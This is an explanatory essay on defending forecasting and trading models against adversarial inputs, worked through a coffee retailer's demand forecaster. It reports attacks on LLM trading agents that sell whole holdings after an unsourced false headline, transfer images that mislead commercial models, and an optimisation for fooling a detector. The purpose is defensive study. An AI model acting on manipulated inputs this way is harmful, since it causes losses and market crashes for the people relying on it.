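*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* shows that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable for one kind of data, but real data may be different. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), images from different classes in standard datasets are further apart than the usual attacks can move them. A classifier could then in principle be both accurate and robust, and the loss would come from how researchers train networks.

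This argument is less convincing for forecasts. Two weeks with almost identical prices, promotions and past sales can have very different demand, whereas a small change to a picture of a dog doesn't produce a picture of a ship. An attacker can therefore easily make the inputs for a slow week look like those for a busy one. Inputs that lead to different outcomes overlap even more when predicting price movements over the next few seconds, where good models are right only slightly more often than chance.

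Another explanation is that the models are too simple. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) discusses Preetum Nakkiran's result that, for one task, no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran suggested that a more complex classifier might avoid the problem. The paper describes Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off theorem as another result about linear classifiers, but that theorem covers every classifier, so a more complex model would not remove the loss in the calendar example.

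Morris and colleagues study classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They prove a limit on how far training against small attacks can move the boundary from that of the best possible classifier for honest data. The two boundaries are never further apart than a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the best boundary is smooth, or a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. The number of extra mistakes also depends on how many cases lie near the boundary.

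The theorem is compatible with the calendar example because it describes what happens as attacks become small while the data stay the same, and the attack in the example is twice as large as the signal in each weak input. The theorem also assumes that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other farther from the boundary.

With limited data, the guarantee requires on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For the coffee forecaster's nine inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is more than 30 trillion examples, ignoring constant factors, so a company with a few years of sales records can take little reassurance from the theorem.

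Kumano proves that in the setting with normally distributed inputs, some loss of clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. Kumano also finds that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn robustness once from many related tasks and apply it to new ones using only examples that nobody has manipulated. A company could then buy a robust model instead of paying for adversarial training itself, though it would still lose accuracy.

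Better training methods may reduce the loss in practice. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, while doing the same with the other images made the network much less robust. The researchers based a new training method partly on this finding. They report that it improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy on three image collections, compared with four common methods and 14 recent ones. This suggests that standard adversarial training loses some accuracy unnecessarily, but not that a better method could avoid the whole loss.

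A company can also combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one, as MixedNUTS does. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the per-value limit in Bunzel's comparison, MixedNUTS came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary model. It was 4.3 percentage points less accurate, while the average gap was 12.0 points.

### How common attacks must be

Whether a robust model is worth having depends on how often rivals attack. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that a rival alters as much as the budget allows. If the robust model is $c$ points less accurate on honest inputs and $b$ points more accurate on attacked ones, it makes fewer mistakes overall when $ab>(1-a)c$, or

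$$a>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate on clean inputs than the best ordinary model. If attacks reduce the ordinary model's accuracy to 0%, the robust model is 75.3 points more accurate on attacked inputs. The robust model is therefore more accurate overall when attacks affect more than $5.9/81.2$, or about 7%, of inputs. For a weekly forecast, that would be about four weeks a year.

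| Comparison | Lost on honest inputs | Gained on attacked inputs | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar instead of 400 weak inputs | 2.7 points | 92.7 points | 3% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model | 5.9 points | 75.3 points | 7% |
| Average robust CIFAR-10 model, matched design | 7.6 points | 53.4 points | 12% |
| Average robust CIFAR-100 model, matched design | 17.5 points | 32.1 points | 35% |
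| Half weight on $x_2$, with ε = 1 | 0.25 squared error | 0.50 squared error | 33% |
| Retrained trading network | About 10 points | At most about 10 points | At least 50% |

The CIFAR rows use the limit of 8 steps per value and assume that the ordinary model is always wrong under attack. The last row assumes that the attack reduces the ordinary trading network to guessing and that the retrained one keeps all of its accuracy. But the attack still worked on about 70% of the retrained network's forecasts, so the true break-even rate is probably higher.

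A company that expects few attacks can use milder protection. In the example with two inputs, the best weight on $x_2$ is $1/(1+a\varepsilon^2)$ when a rival attacks in a fraction $a$ of weeks. If the rival attacks in one week out of ten with $\varepsilon=1$, the best weight is 0.91 and the average error is 0.091. A retailer with no protection would give $x_2$ full weight and have an average error of 0.100, while one that prepared for constant attacks would give it half weight and have an average error of 0.275.

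Mistakes also differ in cost. If a mistake under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even rate becomes

$$\frac{c}{kb+c}.$$

With $k=10$, the figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model falls from 7% to 0.8%. A rival could cause mistakes this expensive by attacking just before Christmas or by pushing the forecasts for many products in the same direction. With $k=0.1$, the figure rises to 44%.

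For sales forecasts, the size of each error matters more than the number of errors. In the earlier stock-ordering example, a forecast that was 30 bags too high cost the retailer $18, and one that was 150 bags too high cost $414. Suppose a robust model's forecasts are always 30 bags too high, while an ordinary model's are exactly right in weeks without an attack and 150 bags too high in weeks with one. The robust model's errors cost the retailer less on average if attacks occur in more than $18/414$ of weeks, or about 4%.

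The relevant attack rate is the one the company would face without protection. A robust model may deter rivals so well that the company sees no attacks and thinks it wasted its money. The company still loses accuracy every week. If protection stops all attacks, the break-even attack rate for the best CIFAR-10 model is slightly lower, at about 6%.

### Competition on accuracy

Lost accuracy can also mean lost customers. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, studied markets in which each customer uses a company whose prediction is right for them and picks at random if several are right. With two companies, the market share of company 1 is

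$$\tfrac12(A_1+D_1),$$

where $A_1$ is its accuracy and $D_1$ is the share of customers for whom only company 1 is right. These customers count twice because company 1 doesn't have to share them.

Their model contains no attackers, but they can be added. Suppose two companies use the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model and make the same mistakes, so each has 49.75% of the market. If one switches to the most robust model, and its rival is right in every case where it is right, its share of unattacked cases falls to 46.8%. If attacks affect only the company that switches, it gains 37.65 points in attacked cases, so switching still breaks even when about 7% of cases are attacked.

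If an attack affects both companies, as false data in a shared price feed might, only the robust company makes correct predictions. It then wins all the customers it serves correctly (75.3%) instead of half of them, and the break-even rate falls to about 4%.

A less accurate model can win customers even without an attack. Suppose two companies are each right for the same 90% of customers and split them evenly, so each has 45% of the market. One then adopts a model that is right for only 88% but serves 6% whom its competitor gets wrong. Its share rises to $\tfrac12(88+6)=47\%$, and its competitor's rises to 49%. Einav and Rosenfeld found in their experiments that giving up some accuracy in this way was common and effective. A robust model could have the same advantage if it made different mistakes from its competitors' models, but when those models are 99.5% accurate, few customers are left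 to win this way.

Competition makes robustness more expensive if customers choose a supplier by its published accuracy on clean data. Suppose the robust company also loses a tenth of its customers because its test score is lower. If its income depends on the number of correct predictions it sells, its break-even rate rises from 7% to about 18%. Frankel and Kartik make a similar point about lending. When many banks compete, a bank that deliberately gives less weight to credit data puts itself at a disadvantage, even if all the banks would make better decisions if they all did the same.

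## Protecting a predictor that must read contested data

A company that doesn't want to give up accuracy can also add protection outside the model. It can check data at the point of collection, limit how much any input can change the forecast, and restrict what it does based on a single forecast.

### Checking the source

*Provenance* is a record of where each value came from, when it arrived and how the sender proved its identity. With this record, the retailer can reject a price file that someone altered on the way, and after an attack it can find the forecasts that used bad data. Setting this up mostly takes engineering work. Provenance fails when the false value comes from a genuine source, such as a rival's own website.

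The same weakness affects news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a second study of trading agents, Wang and Saxena (2026) replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The hoaxes had originally appeared through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the sender's name would probably not have caught any of them.

Comparing sources helps if their data can differ. The retailer could use its usual servers to collect a rival's price, then collect it again through home internet connections, where its requests look like those of ordinary shoppers. A price shown only to bots would then appear as a gap between the two readings. The comparison fails if the sources share an origin, as when several vendors resell one company's data or a news site copies another's story.

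Delay is useful against short-lived signals. If the retailer reads a rival's price every hour and uses the median of the week's 168 readings, a one-hour price cut at three in the morning has almost no effect. The rival would have to keep the price low for about three and a half days to bring the median down to the new price. The drawback is that the retailer reacts just as slowly to a genuine cut. Delay also does little against a false price that only bots see, because the rival can keep showing it at almost no cost.

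### Limiting what one input can do

A company with several readings of the same quantity can combine them so that one false reading has little influence. Suppose five feeds report a rival's price as $8.94, $8.98, $9.00, $9.02 and $9.06, and an attacker makes some of them report $6 instead. The trimmed mean in the table leaves out the highest and lowest readings and averages the other three.

| Feeds that report $6 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
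|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| The $9.00 feed | $8.40 | $8.98 | $8.98 |
| The $9.00 and $9.06 feeds | $7.79 | $7.97 | $8.94 |
| The $9.00, $9.02 and $9.06 feeds | $7.18 | $6.98 | $6.00 |

One false feed moves the mean by 60 cents and the other two measures by 2 cents. The median also withstands two false feeds, but three can move it to any value.

The coffee forecaster uses the lowest price among rivals, which a single false listing can set. The median price would be much harder to move, but it would also hide a real price cut by one competitor, which matters because shoppers look for the cheapest seller. The second-lowest price is a compromise, since a rival would need two false listings to push it below the lowest real price.

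Medians work less well for review scores, because most products on a site might have a median of four or five, and the forecaster would learn very little from them. They do still limit the effect of fake reviews. If 20 customers gave a product five stars and 20 gave it four, then 20 fake one-star reviews would lower the median from 4.5 to 4, but the average from 4.5 to about 3.3.

The retailer can also cap an input. Suppose each 1,000 extra page visits add 0.02 to the network's output $f$, so 5,000 fake visits raise the forecast by about 10%. If the retailer counts at most 2,000 visits above the usual level, the same attack raises the forecast by 4%. A real surge of 5,000 visits before Christmas would also count as 2,000.

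Dropping an input removes its influence entirely but reduces accuracy, as the last section described. The retailer has to consider every input, including those that describe other products. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked a network that forecast ten electricity series together. They never altered the history of the series they were targeting. Changing one of the other nine raised the target's forecast error by 20%, and changing five raised it by 102%. A second method, which drew the changes at random from a learned distribution, raised the error by 214% by changing about five series. If a retailer forecasts coffee and tea with one network, fake visits to the tea page could distort the coffee forecast.

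### Averaging over random noise

*Randomised smoothing* protects a finished model by running it many times. The company adds random noise to the inputs, runs the model on each noisy copy and, for a classifier, takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Suppose a model predicts either a busy or a slow week, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the model answers "busy" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. If $p$ is above one half, no change to the inputs with an overall length below

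$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)=1.28$ and $R=0.32$.

The proof asks which model would be easiest to mislead. An attack of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that distance. The worst case is a model whose boundary between "busy" and "slow" runs straight across the direction of the shift, and for that model the share of "busy" answers falls to

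$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as the attack is shorter than $R$. The result is a *certificate*, a proof that covers every attack within the radius for any kind of model. The company has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, a cautious lower limit for $p$ is about 0.884, which reduces the radius to 0.30.

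More noise gives a larger certified radius but hides more real information. On ImageNet photographs, a smoothed network with $\sigma=0.25$ classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified against changes of length 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of images were both correct and certified against changes of length 3. Smoothing also multiplies the computation required, which matters for a trading firm but hardly for a small network that runs once a week.

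Smoothing does not make a linear classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that the smoothed classifier is identical to the original, so the certificate only measures how far each input already is from the decision boundary.

### What a certificate covers in business data

The radius measures the combined change across all the inputs, so its meaning depends on their units. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 32 cents if the retailer records prices in dollars, but only about a third of a cent if it records them in cents. Standardising the inputs makes them comparable, but the certificate still covers only small changes. Suppose the rival's price has a standard deviation of 50 cents and page visits have one of 2,000. The certificate then covers a false price cut of 16 cents or 640 fake visits, and less of each if the rival uses both. A false cut of $1 or 5,000 fake visits is far outside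 it.

Some versions of smoothing use a different amount of noise for each input, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). If input $i$ receives noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the certificate covers all changes for which

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2<\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2 .$$

The retailer could then leave its own price and the time of year untouched and add noise only to the four inputs that a rival can change. To cover a false price cut of $1 with $p=0.9$, it would need noise with a standard deviation of 78 cents, which is more than the rival's price varies. With that much noise, the model would make little use of the rival's price.

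For a numerical forecast, the company averages the noisy runs instead of taking a vote. This needs no retraining, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, give a simple certificate for the average. If the noisy forecasts have a variance of $C$, an attack needs a length of at least

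$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\right)}$$

to move the average by $\epsilon$. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the noisy coffee forecasts have a standard deviation of 40 bags, so that $C=1{,}600$. An attack then needs a length of at least 0.35 to move the forecast by 100 bags. Zhang and Frank obtain a larger radius by also measuring the gradient of the average. If the forecast is almost linear nearby, the radius in this example rises to about 0.63. They tested the method on predicting the angle of rotated digits, not on business data.

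Liu and colleagues compared smoothing with adversarial training in which the simulated attacker learned along with the model. The table gives forecast errors on two datasets under the largest attack of the first type.

| Data | Defence | Error, no attack | Error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.464 |
| Road traffic | Smoothing | 0.153 | 0.424 |
| Road traffic | Adversarial training | 0.184 | 0.197 |
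| Electricity | None | 0.285 | 0.828 |
| Electricity | Smoothing | 0.218 | 0.833 |
| Electricity | Adversarial training | 0.215 | 0.750 |

Smoothing and adversarial training both lowered the error on honest data here, so protection doesn't always reduce accuracy. But smoothing gave little or no protection against these large attacks, and adversarial training worked well only on the traffic data. The smoothed model had also trained on noisy inputs, and that training alone gave similar results, so averaging the runs added little.

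A certificate doesn't show that a forecast is right, since a model that always predicts 1,000 bags would have a perfect one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model can certify an input that someone has already altered. If the false price arrives before the retailer computes the certificate, the certificate describes the area around the false price. It is still useful if the retailer knows that the rival's change was smaller than the certificate's radius, because the unaltered price would then have produced the same answer. Cullen and colleagues also advise companies to keep certificates private, since attackers can use them to find weak inputs.

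### Prediction intervals under attack

Many forecasters give a range as well as a single number. In *split conformal prediction*, the company tests a trained model on $n$ past cases held out of training and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, it takes the error at rank $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, and extends the range by that amount above and below each new forecast. With 99 past cases, it uses the 90th smallest error. The interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, provided that new cases resemble the past ones.

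An attack breaks that condition. In the coffee example, demand has a standard deviation of 100 bags, so a 90% interval around an unmanipulated forecast of 1,000 runs from about 835 to 1,165. If a false price lowers the forecast to 850, the interval moves to 685–1,015, which is just as narrow but contains the true demand only 56% of the time.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, also apply an attack to the past cases before ranking the errors. If the coffee retailer did this with false prices that lowered each forecast by 150 bags, the margin would grow from 165 to about 278 bags. The interval would then contain true demand 90% of the time under that attack, but the retailer would have to work with a much wider range every week.

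The company also has to guess how strong the attack will be. In theory, calibrating against a stronger attack shifts the range of attacks over which coverage stays near the target, but doesn't widen that range. Qian and Xing tested this on four image collections with a target of 90%, and coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths. Adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. Their test attacks took only one gradient step, so a stronger search might have lowered coverage further.

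Another approach is to compute the interval from data the attacker can't reach. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that give advice on machine maintenance. The monitor estimates a machine's remaining life from sensor readings alone, so false text can't change the interval. The coffee retailer could likewise make a second forecast from the five inputs that a rival can't easily change. That forecast would be less accurate. If its errors had a standard deviation of 130 bags, its 90% interval would run from 786 to 1,214, so an attacked forecast of 850 would not look suspicious. The check would work better across many products, because 100 forecasts that were all 15% too low would be hard to explain by chance.

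### Limits on orders and trades

The retailer can also limit how far the main forecast may fall below the second one, for example to 10%. The false forecast of 850 then becomes 900, the retailer orders 875 bags instead of 825, and the attack costs it about $165 in expected profit instead of $330. In a week when demand really falls to 850, the limit costs the retailer about $50 in unsold coffee. The limit therefore pays off unless such real falls are more than about three times as common as attacks.

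Price bounds work the same way, though in the pricing simulations described earlier they prevented heavy losses but did not restore profits. Human review is slower but can catch errors that fixed rules miss. It fails if the reviewer sees only the data that misled the model, so someone reviewing a low coffee order would need to look up the rival's price independently.

Such limits are rare in published designs for trading agents. Wang and Saxena assessed 15 academic designs selected from 127 papers. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model's answer. No design both recorded where its news came from and required a second source. Seven designs had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or a maximum position outside the language model. One release, QuantAgent, lacked the risk agent and the loss limit that its paper described.

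The designs fall short of what regulators expect from ordinary trading software. In the United States, for example, brokers that give customers access to the market must block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The designs are research prototypes, and none of the released code can send an order to a broker, so a company that adopts one could add the missing controls itself. The ratings also involve judgement. When the researchers had a language model rate the designs separately, its ratings differed from theirs in 53% of cases.

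### A simulated market of 400 agents

To measure the effect of the missing controls, Wang and Saxena first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash how they would trade a holding of 300 shares. After an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

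The researchers then built a market of simulated agents that traded with these measured probabilities. It had the following assumptions:

- There is one share with a true value of $100. *Value traders* know this value, buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it.
- Each agent holds 300 shares, decides once every four minutes and sells everything in a single order. Four minutes is roughly how long TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, needs for a decision.
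- The market is thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%.
- The false headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Without any agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.

With 400 agents, one false headline pushed the price at least 5% below its true value in every run. This happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, and in 2% of runs with 100. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 such agents, including for two shocks that involve no false news: a large seller and a crash that begins outside the agents.

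| Controls | False headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The order freeze stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both work without a language model, so a false story can't stop them from acting. Requiring a second source prevents the headline crash but has no effect when agents react to prices. It is also fragile, since 88% of runs still crashed when a random half of the 400 agents lacked the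 check.

A loss limit has to freeze the agent rather than sell its shares. When the researchers used automatic sales at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks turned into price falls of more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next. The freeze also stops agents when there is no shock. In an hour without one, 400 agents that followed Gemini's decisions were stopped an average of 2.4 times. The exchanges' trading pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the pause compares the price with its recent average.

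The result depends partly on the agents acting at about the same time. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, though 600 still caused one in 97%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Freezing probably looks better in these simulations than it would in practice, because the value traders always know the true value and bring the price back to it. On a real exchange, an agent that stops trading might be left holding a share that keeps falling.

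### Why untested defences fail

A company can't rely on a defence just because it worked in a published experiment. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the original studies had tried to test against attackers who knew the defence. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that breaking one detector, which set traps for attackers inside an image network, took two and a half hours from the first look at its code.

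Detectors have a particular weakness. A detector is another model that reads the same inputs, so an attacker can search for a change that misleads both. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+c\,D(x+\delta),$$

where $t$ is the forecast it wants and $c$ sets how much it cares about staying hidden. The price-feed detectors described earlier failed even without this extra step. Other defences only mask the gradient, and they fail once the attacker estimates it another way or uses a surrogate.

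In a fair test, the attacker knows the finished defence and adapts to it, limited only by the threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a company must repeat the test whenever it changes the defence. The company should also try several attacks and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. If one attack misleads a model on 30 of 100 weeks and another misleads it on a different 30, robust accuracy is at most 40%, not 70%. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy worked against all thirteen defences. They conclude that nobody can automate such tests, because someone has to study each defence and look for its weak point.

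Replaying a famous attack is a poor test of a language model because its training data may include the attack. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of decisions after the false 2013 tweet about the White House, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the story a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of decisions.

### Secrecy and a mix of models

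Keeping a model secret takes little effort, but it doesn't stop attacks developed on other models that also work on this one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* used projected gradient descent on public image models to alter images, which then misled commercial systems whose design the researchers did not know. The researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". GPT-5.4 labeled the events fake in 67.5% of trials, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

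Using several models might help, since these rates differ widely, but seven of the eight images misled all six systems at least once in five tries. After the false headline, the simulated market crashed as often with a mix of the three language models as with DeepSeek alone. Giving agents five different investing styles cut the crash rate to 4% with 200 agents, but with 400 agents the market crashed in every run.

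Models may protect each other better when they read different inputs. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an attack built on a network that forecast each series separately did a third as much damage to the network that forecast ten series together. A second forecast based on safe inputs would probably help a coffee retailer more than a second network that reads the same false price.

### A procedure for the coffee retailer

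The retailer doesn't need every defence. It can choose among them in five steps.

1. **List the inputs a rival can change.** The coffee forecaster has four, as listed earlier. Next to each, the retailer writes how a rival could change it and what that would cost.

2. **Measure what each input is worth.** The retailer retrains the network without each input in turn and compares the forecasts on past weeks, in dollars of profit. It also leaves out related inputs together. The review score and the number of new reviews may carry similar information, so that either looks worthless alone while losing both is expensive.

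3. **Find the worst case within a realistic budget.** The retailer can try all 108,171 combinations from the earlier example on 52 past weeks, which takes about 5.6 million runs of a small network. The budget is itself a guess. Kireev and colleagues found that training against an attacker with a fixed budget can protect poorly against one that spends according to what it stands to gain, so the retailer should repeat the search with a larger budget.

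4. **Choose a control for each input.** If dropping an input costs $c$ dollars every week and keeping it costs $W$ dollars in a week with an attack, dropping it pays when attacks occur in more than $c/W$ of weeks. The table uses invented figures.

| Input | Weekly cost of dropping it | Loss in an attacked week | Break-even attack rate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rival price | $40 | $330 | 12% | Keep, but also collect it through home connections |
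| Page visits | $15 | $120 | 13% | Keep, with a cap |
| Review score and number of new reviews | $2 | $60 | 3% | Drop both |

5. **Attack the protected system.** The retailer adds the 10% limit on the forecast, then asks someone who knows all the controls to beat them. That person might show the false price to home connections too, or aim for a forecast just inside the limit. If the remaining loss is more than the retailer can accept, it changes the controls and repeats the test.
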